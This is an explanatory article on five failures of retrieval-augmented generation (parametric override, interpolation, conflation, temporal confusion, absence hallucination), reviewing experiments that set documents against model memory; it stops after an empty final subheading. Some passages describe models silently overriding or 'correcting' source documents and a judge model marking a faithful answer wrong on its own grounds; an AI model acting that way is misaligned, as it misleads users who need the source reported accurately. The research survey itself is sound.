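# Five ways retrieval-augmented generation produces unsupported answers

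## How retrieval-augmented generation works and the five failures

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search system finds passages that seem relevant in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in a 2020 paper. RAG has since become the usual way to build a question-answering system on material outside a model's training data, such as a company's internal manuals or this week's news.

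Without retrieval, a language model answers from parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. This knowledge excludes private files and anything after the knowledge cut-off, the date when the training data end. Retrieval fills these gaps by supplying documents, and it also lets readers check the answer against a source. But a model can still produce an answer that the right page doesn't support, and it often answers even when it has only the wrong pages. Engineers who build RAG systems describe these unsupported answers with loosely defined terms, five of which are parametric override, context interpolation, conflation, temporal confusion and absence hallucination.

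### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval-augmented generation system cuts its documents into chunks, passages short enough to search and retrieve one at a time. The crudest and most common method, according to Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, is to cut at a fixed length, such as every 100 words. Subtler methods look for the point where the subject changes. A bad cut can keep the system from finding an answer that is in its documents. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of a kind common in industry to study its mistakes. They asked it what platform a company named Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The search found the right document, but the sentence with the words "online booking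 platform" had been cut off into another chunk, and the system answered that the platform "is not specified".

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model also turns each question into a vector, and the retriever returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. If *q* is the question's vector and *c* is a chunk's, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them, *q·c* / (|*q*||*c*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This score only approximates relevance. For a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the same pipeline missed the chunk with the answer (the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form) because that chunk used "the country" instead of "the Philippines".

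Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved chunk together with the question, reorders the list and passes on only the top few. The reranker can also drop chunks needed for the answer. In one test question, about which of two defendants had the longer sentence, the retriever found the chunk with an eight-year sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to pass on. The system answered with the defendant who had a four-year sentence.

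The search ranks chunks relative to one another, so unless the designers set a minimum score, it returns the five best even if none is relevant to the question. *The Retrieval Emptiness Problem* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes these as the five "least-bad" chunks. They are returned in the same form as good ones.

The system then builds the prompt and runs the model. MongoDB, a database company, describes the prompt as the user's question, the retrieved passages and some instructions, typically to answer from those passages. The text supplied with the question is called the context. The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and at each step the context and the weights together determine the probabilities of what comes next. This mixing is intentional, because without its training the model could not read the passages or write a sentence. But the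 model also learns facts in training, and nothing in an ordinary pipeline disables those facts while preserving its ability to use language. The finished answer does not show which words were influenced by the documents.

### Supported and true

Two questions about an answer are easy to run together. Faithfulness is whether the context supports it. Factual accuracy is whether it is true of the world. Take an invented shop whose web page allows customers 21 days to return a kettle and has nothing on who pays the postage. All four combinations can occur:

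| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the context** | "21 days", and the page is up to date | "21 days", but the shop cut the limit to 14 last week and nobody changed the page |
| **Not supported by the context** | "21 days, postage free", and the shop does happen to pay the postage | "30 days", when the page gives 21 and the page is right |

Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination ("hallucination" is the field's general word for plausible but unfounded output). In their example of unfaithfulness, the retrieved passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. They use "faithfulness" more broadly than the table does. They also count a model as unfaithful if it answers a question it should have translated, or divides 8 by 2 and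 gets 3.

The lower left cell causes the most trouble. *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), a post from Singapore Management University, discusses RAG answers that are true but that no source states, and finds it hard to separate helpful inference from fabrication. If the shop's page allows 21 days, it surely supports "three weeks". "You can still return it on Sunday" assumes the shop is open that day, which most readers would accept, but "postage free" has no support.

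Evaluators disagree about whether a claim that is unsupported but true should count as an error. The hallucination metric in LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Hallucination*, a vendor's documentation page, counts only claims that are both unsupported and false, so it does not penalize a lucky guess. A test that compares answers with an answer key also misses these cases. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that a correct final answer does not show whether the model followed the retrieved evidence or its memory, and a system that is right from memory today may be wrong once the shop changes its rules.

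All five failures below are failures of faithfulness. Whether the answer is also false is a further question, and sometimes it is not.

### Five wrong answers about a kettle

A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a kettle and who pays the postage. With the kettle page in its context, a faithful chatbot would answer that the customer has 21 days and that the page does not cover postage. The second part is an abstention, a statement that the answer is unknown or not in the documents.

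Suppose the chatbot answers "30 days", a common limit in retail that the model will have seen in many return policies during training. This is parametric override, in which the model gives an answer from memory that differs from the one in the context. tianpan.co's *The Knowledge Contamination Problem* (2026) describes a team whose search over internal documentation retrieves the right passages while users keep getting stale answers. *Why Your RAG System Lies*, an article from the training site GenAI Systems Lab, gives an example similar to the kettle one, in which a staff handbook sets a notice period of 30 days but the model answers with the more familiar two weeks.

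In context interpolation, the retrieved context covers the subject of the question but lacks a needed detail, which the model makes up. In the answer "21 days, postage free", for example, the limit is right but the postage is made up. Huang and colleagues describe a question about which university the discoverer of penicillin attended. The retrieved passage covers Alexander Fleming and his discovery but not his education, and the model answers Oxford, although Fleming trained in London. The made-up detail can also be a negative one. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The retrieved chunks covered 2018 but not fundraising, and their system answered that the company "did not raise any funds". This is premise denial, which means asserting without evidence that the thing asked about does not exist. It is easy to mistake for an abstention,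 but it is an unsupported claim.

Suppose the search also returns the shop's toaster page, which offers free return postage on toasters. The answer is again "21 days, postage free", but this time each half appears in a chunk and only the combination is wrong. Conflation joins details from different chunks into a claim found in none of them. When Leung and colleagues asked what sentences two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz, had received, the answer gave four years for Ward and then said that Ruiz could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days, although Ruiz had received five years. The researchers concluded that the model had treated facts about the two defendants as related and combined them.

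The model might also answer "21 days, if you have the receipt". The shop once asked for receipts but dropped the rule last year. Temporal confusion mixes facts that were true at different times, typically an outdated fact from the model's training and a current one from a source. The outdated fact can also come from an old document still in the collection, which is how Rotavision, a company that sells monitoring for RAG systems, uses the term. In its example, a search on foreign investment limits in Indian insurance returns a 2015 circular with a limit of 49% and a 2021 amendment with a limit of 74%. The model might then answer that the limit "ranges from 49-74%", which misstates both documents.

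Finally, the search may miss the kettle page and return pages about vacuum cleaners, and the chatbot still answers "30 days". This is absence hallucination, in which the model answers even though retrieval found nothing relevant to the question.

### Sorting an answer

The kettle answers already show that nobody can assign these labels from the answer alone. "30 days" is an override if the kettle page was in the context and an absence hallucination if it was not, and "21 days, postage free" changes its label with the arrival of the toaster page. Anyone sorting errors therefore needs a record of the chunks that the model received. With that in hand, one can split the answer into separate claims, set aside those that the context supports, and put four questions to each of the rest:

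1. Is there anything on the matter in the context? If there is nothing, the claim is an absence hallucination.
2. Is the needed detail there? If it is, and the claim contradicts it, look first to parametric override. If it is missing, the claim is provisionally a context interpolation. (Research at Google calls context that contains everything needed to answer "sufficient".)
3. Does each part of the claim appear in some chunk? If every part does but no chunk puts them together, the label becomes conflation.
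4. Do the parts date from different times? If so, the claim is a temporal confusion, whatever else it may be.

The receipt condition shows why the question about dates is necessary. Neither the kettle page nor any other chunk mentions receipts, so the condition looks like an interpolation. Only someone who remembers last year's policy, or can look it up, will recognise it as a rule that used to apply. A sorter who works only from the context will therefore tend to undercount temporal confusion.

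Some answers should get two labels. If the shop itself allowed 30 days until last year, answering "30 days" when the current page gives a different period is both an override and a temporal confusion. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in *When Facts Change*, study this overlap using facts that have changed since a model's knowledge cut-off. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give a football example: Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final may still answer "Argentina", even with a report of the match in its context. Both labels apply because "override" describes which source prevailed, while "temporal confusion" explains why the two disagreed.

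An answer that accurately repeats an outdated page gets no label, because the context supports it and the fault lies with whoever maintains the documents. GenAI Systems Lab does include this among its five failures, with some reason, since a customer could be misled by a 2021 price list in 2024.

The line between interpolation and absence is less clear than the procedure suggests, because it depends on how broadly one defines "the matter asked about". The vacuum-cleaner pages contain nothing on returning kettles, but they may contain something on returning goods to this shop, in which case only a detail is missing. The Fleming case is ambiguous in the same way, since the passage is about him but doesn't cover his schooling. A rough test is to ask what an honest assistant with only those pages would tell the customer. "The page doesn't cover postage" suggests interpolation, while "I can't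 find anything on kettles" suggests absence.

What looks like absence can also be conflation. If the vacuum-cleaner page gives a limit of 30 days, the number does have a source, and the error is attaching it to the wrong appliance. Leung and colleagues record a similar case, in which they asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium traded on. Their documents did not include this information, but irrelevant chunks mentioned New York, and the system answered that it was the New York Stock Exchange.

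Classifying an answer, even carefully, doesn't establish what caused it. Free return postage is common enough that a model might have supplied it from memory without using the toaster page in its context. Finding out would require removing the toaster page and asking again.

Leung and colleagues hand-labelled 406 answers that a language model had marked as wrong and confirmed 377 of them as errors. They then had a classifier, also built on a language model, assign each error to one of four pipeline stages and to types within a catalogue of sixteen. The classifier agreed with the human labels on the stage 57.8% of the time and on the type 40.3% of the time, which is a reason to read any automatic count of failure types with care. The researchers had done the labelling themselves because they thought it needed people who understood every stage of a RAG system, and they state that their types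 overlap.

### Practitioners' names and research terms

Practitioners use these five names, but they are not a research standard, and the set has no identifiable originator. Other sources classify these failures differently. The site tianpan.co uses the term "parametric memory override". Rotavision lists seven failures, including "parametric gap-filling", which is close to interpolation. In its example, a passage gives a company's founding year and line of business, and the model produces an annual revenue from it. GenAI Systems Lab's "aggregation hallucination" overlaps with conflation, and Future AGI's *What Is RAG Hallucination?*, another vendor's page, separates "missing-evidence" from "ignored-evidence" hallucinations. Researchers also have their own schemes, such as the four error types in RAGTruth, a collection of hand-labelled answers.

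Two research classifications are especially useful for placing the five failures. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by where the disagreeing statements are. In a context-memory conflict, the context disagrees with what the model learned in training. In the survey's example, the question is which team has won the most football World Cups. A passage in the context names Italy, with four titles, but the model learned in training that Brazil has won five. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the context disagree with each other, as when something else in the same conversation names Argentina. In an intra-memory conflict, what the model learned in training is inconsistent, so it gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes.

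The World Cup case is also a reminder that a model's memory is sometimes a better source than the retrieved context. Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between the two to two causes. If the world has changed since training, the context is presumably right. If someone has planted misinformation in the documents, the context is wrong, and a model that overrides it is accurate but unfaithful to the context. They criticise existing remedies for not distinguishing between these situations.

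Huang and colleagues sort by the place where the process broke down. Retrieval failure covers badly handled questions, unreliable or outdated sources, and faults in chunking and embedding. Generation bottleneck covers what goes wrong after the chunks have reached the model, for instance when irrelevant passages mislead it, when the context conflicts with its memory, or when it makes poor use of material in the middle of a long context. The fit with the five names is rough:

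| Failure | Conflict, after Xu and colleagues | Breakdown, after Huang and colleagues | Nearest type in Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric override | Context against memory | Generation | Parametric overreliance |
| Context interpolation | None | Often retrieval, then generation | Fabricated content or abstention failure |
| Conflation | None, as a rule | Generation, often after irrelevant chunks | Misinterpretation |
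| Temporal confusion | Context against memory, or context against context | Generation, or retrieval if the source is outdated | Chronological inconsistency, in part |
| Absence hallucination | None | Retrieval, then generation | Abstention failure |

Some cells in the conflict column are empty because a conflict needs two statements that disagree. When the context has nothing on postage, there is nothing for the model's guess to disagree with. Conflation usually involves no conflict either, because the kettle page and the toaster page are both correct and compatible. Research on knowledge conflicts therefore applies directly to override and to much of temporal confusion, but only indirectly to the rest. A conflict within the model's own memory has no counterpart among the five failures, though it could appear in an absence hallucination if the customer asked about the kettle twice in different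 words and got 30 days and then 28.

The types in Leung and colleagues need similar caution, since a familiar name may cover a different thing. Their example of parametric overreliance is a question about a company's total liabilities that the documents could not answer. The model used general financial knowledge to work out a figure of $85 million, adding and subtracting sums for acquisitions, financing and similar items. There was no stated total to override, so this is an interpolation by the definitions above. They also divide made-up answers by whether the question was answerable. They use "fabricated content" for answerable questions and "abstention failure" mainly for questions whose answer the collection lacks. Interpolation and absence depend instead on what reached the model. If the shop's kettle page has a postage rule one paragraph further down, but the chunking cut it off, "postage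 free" is still an interpolation. However, an engineer who tried to fix it by changing the model would be working on the wrong stage.

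## Parametric override in experiments that set a document against memory

To observe parametric override, an experimenter needs a fact that the model holds in memory and a document that contradicts it. The usual procedure is to ask a question with no document and note the answer, then write or alter a document so that it gives a different answer, add it to the context and ask again. If the second answer matches the document, the model followed its context. If it matches the first answer, memory prevailed. Many papers report the outcome as a memorization ratio,

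*M* = *m* / (*m* + *d*),

where *m* is the number of answers from memory and *d* the number from the document. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, and there can be a lot of them.

If researchers don't also ask the question without a document, a model may look faithful only because it has no answer in memory and follows the document by default. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never overrode a false statement about who wrote a book. When the researchers asked who wrote the books without giving a document, most of those models did not name a single author correctly.

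### From swapped names to fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested versions of T5, an early language model, that they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They took questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number and replaced that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. In one altered passage about the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought, the model still answered Germany.

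When a passage was altered to give a different answer, a model trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither the altered passage nor the original answer. For example, when an altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

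Override was most common on questions from the model's own training set or close to them. On these questions, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to 50% or more in the largest (11 billion). Models trained on poorly retrieved passages, which often lacked the answer, ignored the altered passage more often. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It therefore seems that these models learned override in training and that different training can largely remove it.

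Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models could easily detect passages in which only a name had been swapped. For example, a passage edited to name London as the US capital might still mention the Washington Monument. They therefore had ChatGPT write the contradicting passages from scratch. They asked a model a question, such as who is chief scientist at Google DeepMind, and had it write background text supporting its answer (Demis Hassabis). They then chose a different answer (Jeff Dean) and had ChatGPT invent evidence for it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because this suggested that its memory was not firm.

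"Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth" tested eight models, mainly on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects such as people, films and places. When the document contradicted memory only through swapped names, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept to memory, as T5 had often done in earlier work. When the document was a fluent passage written to contradict memory, the same models mostly followed it. When two fluent passages contradicted memory and none supported it, the memorization ratio (the share of answers that matched memory, out of those that matched either memory or the passages) was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

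When one passage supported the remembered answer and one contradicted it, the ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still gave the remembered answer about half the time when two passages contradicted it and one supported it. Passage order strongly affected some models, including Llama2-7B, a small open model, whose ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. A retrieval system usually supplies several chunks, so an outdated page that agrees with the model's memory can bring back an answer that the current page alone would have replaced.

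In this experiment, the researchers counted ChatGPT's answers as "memory" whether they were right or wrong, and it got almost as many PopQA questions wrong as right. Some of the contradicting passages therefore corrected its mistakes. For example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

### Implausible documents and uncertain memories

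In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the cases that Xie and colleagues had pooled. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, and paired each with a real text that contained the answer. They then altered the answer to varying degrees. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. The name Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

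When memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and memory wrong, both models kept to memory in only about 4% of cases. By this measure, the models of 2024 overrode a correct document much less often than they followed a wrong one. The collection contains far more false documents than a normal one would, so these figures measure how models respond to a conflict but not how often conflicts arise in use.

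The models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the true one. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The source gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to the document's figure when it was 30 mg or 45 mg, even though 45 mg is an overdose.

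Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, defined as the probability it assigned to its own answer before seeing the document. For every ten points this probability rose, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The model also followed the document less when prompted to use its judgement than when prompted to adhere strictly to the document.

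Most of these tests used a single document. When the researchers added four more on similar subjects, GPT-4o followed the false document 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%. But the extra text also reduced Claude Opus's use of correct documents from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### One document, three situations

The early papers seem to disagree about whether models answer from memory or from the document when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that those papers studied different situations, and it tests newer models in each one. The study used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. With each question, the models received one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

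In the simplest condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory, then was told that a new source disagreed, shown the sentence and asked the question again. On 100 of the questions, the models were also tested with two instructions about which source to use. One was to answer only from the document, and the other was to answer from their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

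| Model | Document alone | After the model stated its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

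A subject's fame made little difference when the model had only the document, except for Llama, but it mattered much more once a model had committed to an answer. Claude then followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most famous, and GPT-5.5 did so for 94.6% and 71.0%. Gemini's rate hardly varied with fame. Its low rate under the last instruction shows that it could answer from memory when told to, so its usual deference to the document seems to be a default.

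The way the study reminded a model of its earlier answer also affected how often it followed the sentence. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer and then gave the sentence, the model followed the sentence 98.2% of the time, about as often as with no reminder. The rate dropped to 84.0% only when the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the structure of the conversation. However, only the two-turn prompt said that a new source disagreed, which may account for part of the drop.

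The study derives a rule for each situation from these results and the older ones. If the model is given only a document, the document's quality decides whether the model follows it. If the model's own answer is also presented, the strength of its memory decides (other researchers have traced this competition between document and memory to separate attention heads). If the task names the source to use, that instruction outweighs both factors. On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both tested a document alone and got different results because their documents differed in quality. The higher ratios that Xie and colleagues found with passages on both sides fall under the second rule.

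This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence for it is uneven. Jeripity Venkata never varied the quality of the documents, so the evidence for that part comes from Xie and colleagues, who gave the same models both swapped and fluent passages. Jeripity Venkata also summarises the 2021 result as 47% override across seven models, but Longpre and colleagues report no such figure, and their rates vary widely with the dataset and the model's size.

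The study leaves open how far its results apply to ordinary retrieval. Its documents were one sentence long, whereas a retrieved chunk is usually a paragraph or more. Its questions were mostly about films, books and other works, whose directors and authors stay the same, but many people use retrieval for facts that change. Some earlier work found that a fact's tendency to change predicts resistance better than its fame does. A few of the documents were also absurd. One named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another credited the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier.

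The study also included questions that the models answered incorrectly without a document. Their accuracy from memory ranged from 39.6% to 62.0%, so a model that kept to its original answer was sometimes wrong. In the single-message version of the test, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no clear difference. After stating its own answer, DeepSeek followed the document 53.4% of the time, but about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, so it didn't always keep to memory in the remaining cases.

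The document-only condition most closely resembles an ordinary question to a retrieval system, and in that condition four of the five models almost never overrode the document. The two-turn condition is more like a chatbot that answers from memory, searches when the customer objects, and then has both its first reply and the retrieved page in context.

### When the task names the source

The effect of instructions depends on the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts constant and varied the task. They used questions for which published sources support more than one answer, and asked each in several wordings to find which answer a model consistently gave. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders thrown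 up by an impact, the plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

Copying a sentence from the passage was easy whatever the passage said, but accuracy on the other tasks fell when the passage contradicted the model's memory. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it lost about 31 points if the passage was absurd. This loss is parametric override in a strong model, despite an explicit instruction to rely on the passage.

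These results are much less reassuring than those in Jeripity Venkata's study, where GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The models may account for part of the gap, but the tests also differed. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and their plausible contradictions were backed by real sources. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences about undisputed matters, and the instruction warned that they might be wrong. Testing an instruction with passages like a product's own would better show whether it will work in that product.

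Grading against an answer key is a clean test of override because the grader has no reason to consult memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked thirteen models to mark answers against a key, and then changed the key. For example, if the altered key named a particular driver as the winner of a race, an answer with that name should be marked correct, whoever actually won. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true key to 49.8% with one altered at random. Half of the answers matched the key, so random guessing would have scored about the same. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the altered key.

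Lee and colleagues then checked whether the models had misunderstood the task. They took questions where the model's remembered answer was wrong and changed the key to match it. The loss of accuracy almost vanished, so the models could mark against a changed key as long as it did not contradict their memory. Newer models and those that reason at length before answering did much better. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, accuracy dropped to 49.3% for the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B, but only to 85.2% for the reasoning version.

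Researchers often use one model to judge whether another has answered faithfully, and the same tendency can lead the judge to mark a faithful answer wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. A model reported the passage accurately, and the answer key required only a "yes" to whether one can treat toothache at home. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was harmful.

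Override can also happen in writing tasks that don't involve answering a question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise or rephrase them. In their opening illustration, a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period, and the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of ancient China without noting the change. They call this harmful factuality hallucination, meaning output that is true of the world but unfaithful to the text.

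GPT-4o's summaries left out 83% of the altered names. They changed 5.35% back to the original, about a third of the names that appeared. Among names central to the text, the model restored 20.51% and kept 24.33% as altered.

The restoration rate depended heavily on how the researchers altered the names. The figures above come from a method that adds random noise to a numerical representation of the name and picks the nearest single word, which can turn Einstein into Bohr but can also reduce a long name to an odd fragment. When GPT-4o chose natural-looking replacements instead, it restored only 2.11% of the names, or roughly a tenth of those that appeared in its summaries. As Xie and colleagues found with questions, a model relies less on memory when the false text is more coherent. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the restorations by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

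### Size, training and wording

Several of the patterns so far come from a few models and one or two ways of asking. Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far these patterns generalise, using 31 open models and a very simple conflict in which a sentence names the wrong capital for a country and a question then asks for the capital. They ran over 47,000 such prompts on 218 countries, and smaller sets on sports, authors, companies and languages.

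Larger models relied more on memory for every kind of fact, though model families varied widely. Fame had a less consistent effect. 17 of the 31 models clearly relied on memory more often for countries that people write about more, but fame made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. They also note that they had to estimate how often each name occurs in the training data.

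Longpre and colleagues had shown that training can change how much a model relies on memory. Here, the direction of the change varied between model families. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, lowered the use of memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

All 31 models followed the document more often when it included a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) supporting the false capital, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. The researchers also tried adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the rate of following from 29% to 93% in one model of the older Pythia family, but often lowered it in other families. A longer context can therefore change how often a model follows the document without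 adding any evidence, so a study that compares a short, clumsy document with a long, fluent one may partly be measuring the effect of length.

The wording of the question mattered most. Replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by as much as 95 points, with the same false statement in the context. A single override rate for a model is therefore of little use without the prompt used to measure it.

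### When a document should lose

Parametric override is always a failure of faithfulness, but whether it is always a fault is disputed. One side argues that it is, because a company that buys a system to report its documents wants to know what they say. Li and colleagues point to law, medicine and science, where people need a source reproduced with its errors intact. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs the wrong date that the witness gave, because the error may matter to the case. If the system corrects an error without saying so, the reader also doesn't learn that the document needs fixing, and can't distinguish the correction from a mistake the system introduced.

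The argument for letting a model override a document is that documents can be wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that a model should weigh what it reads against what it has learned. They note that Google's AI summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages. Longpre and colleagues prefer models to follow the passage in general, but allow that a model may have good reason to doubt an absurd one. When they replaced a date or number in the passage with a name, on questions like those in training, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. They saw this as some accidental protection against planted misinformation.

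If the aim is a true answer, probability theory gives a way to decide. Suppose that there are only two candidates, the document's answer and the remembered one, and that exactly one is right. Suppose also that documents of this kind are right 95% of the time, that the model is 90% sure of its memory, and that the two sources err independently. The disagreement can then arise in two ways:

- The document is right and memory wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.
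- The document is wrong and memory right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

The odds are 0.095 to 0.045, or about 2 to 1 for the document, and the model should follow it. If the model is 99% sure, the two products become 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. The odds are now about 5 to 1 for memory, and the model should disregard the document. With *d* for the document's reliability and *m* for the model's confidence, the general rule is

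odds for the document = *d* / (1 − *d*) × (1 − *m*) / *m*.

The model's memory and the document are equally reliable when *m* equals *d*, so the model should prefer its memory only when *m* is greater than *d*.

Wu and colleagues found that models follow a document less often as their confidence in the remembered answer rises, and this tendency is therefore right in principle. The same reasoning applies to implausible documents. When many answers are possible, the 10% probability left over from the remembered answer is spread across all the alternatives, and a name like Blob Lawnface gets almost none of it. Such a name is also more likely to come from a joke or a faulty file than to belong to a real person.

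The rule requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy. On the ClashEval questions, GPT-4o gave its unaided answers an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were correct. If a model is 99% sure but right in only 90% of such cases, the calculation should use 90%, which favors the document. A model can also be sure of an answer that was true when it was trained but no longer is.

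Most private documents are much more likely to be right than the model's memory. In the kettle example, the model's answer of 30 days is a guess based on what other shops do. Even if 40% of shops like this one allowed 30 days, the odds would favor a page that is right 95% of the time by nearly 30 to 1. Disregarding a document is most justified for well-known, stable facts, which are also the facts people least need retrieval for.

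The opposite error is to follow a false document. The answer is then faithful to its context but misinforms the reader. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested it with 100 questions on which people often hold misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly without documents. Given three false passages, it lost 57% of those correct answers. (The paper calls this figure a "parametric override rate", but it means that documents displaced memory, the reverse of the usage here.)

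GPT-4o also lost 38% of its correct answers when it was given three Wikipedia passages meant to support them. An automatic search had picked these passages and nobody had confirmed that they contained the answer, so some were probably just unhelpful. The model's wrong answers were more confident when the passages were false. Yigit-Sert rated the assertiveness of each wrong answer from 0 to 2, and those given with false passages averaged 1.6 points higher than those given with Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia group therefore averaged at most 0.4, which means that most of its wrong answers were hedged.

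Making a model less likely to wrongly follow a document tends to make it more likely to wrongly keep to memory, and vice versa. Wu and colleagues tested a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document, adjusts for the difference in scale, and keeps the answer with the higher score. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and its rate of wrongly following the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but its rate of wrongly keeping to memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. This net gain on a test full of false documents could become a net loss in a well-kept company archive. Context-aware decoding and other methods that push a model toward its documents reduce errors from memory but increase errors from following false documents.

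A system can avoid part of this choice by reporting what the document says and noting that it conflicts with other information. The lawyer then gets the witness's date, and the patient gets a warning about the 45 mg dose. Models do not yet do this reliably. Sun and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages, one of which matched the model's memory, and expected the answer to present both positions. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when the passage contradicting its memory was absurd and 59.7 when it was plausible.

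## Context interpolation in experiments that remove a needed detail

An experimenter can produce context interpolation by deleting the detail needed to answer a question from a document, while leaving the question and most of the text unchanged. A faithful model answers when given the complete document and abstains when given the altered one. If a model still answers after the deletion, it has supplied the missing detail itself.

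Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, used this design in a test called PFaithBench. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The complete passage gives the year as 1852. The altered passage still mentions the start of compulsory education but omits the place and the year. It keeps a list of court cases and their dates.

Many earlier tests asked one set of questions with the answer in the context and a different set without it. If a model did worse on one set, those questions might have been harder. Asking each question both with and without the answer in the context rules out that explanation.

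### The same question with and without the answer

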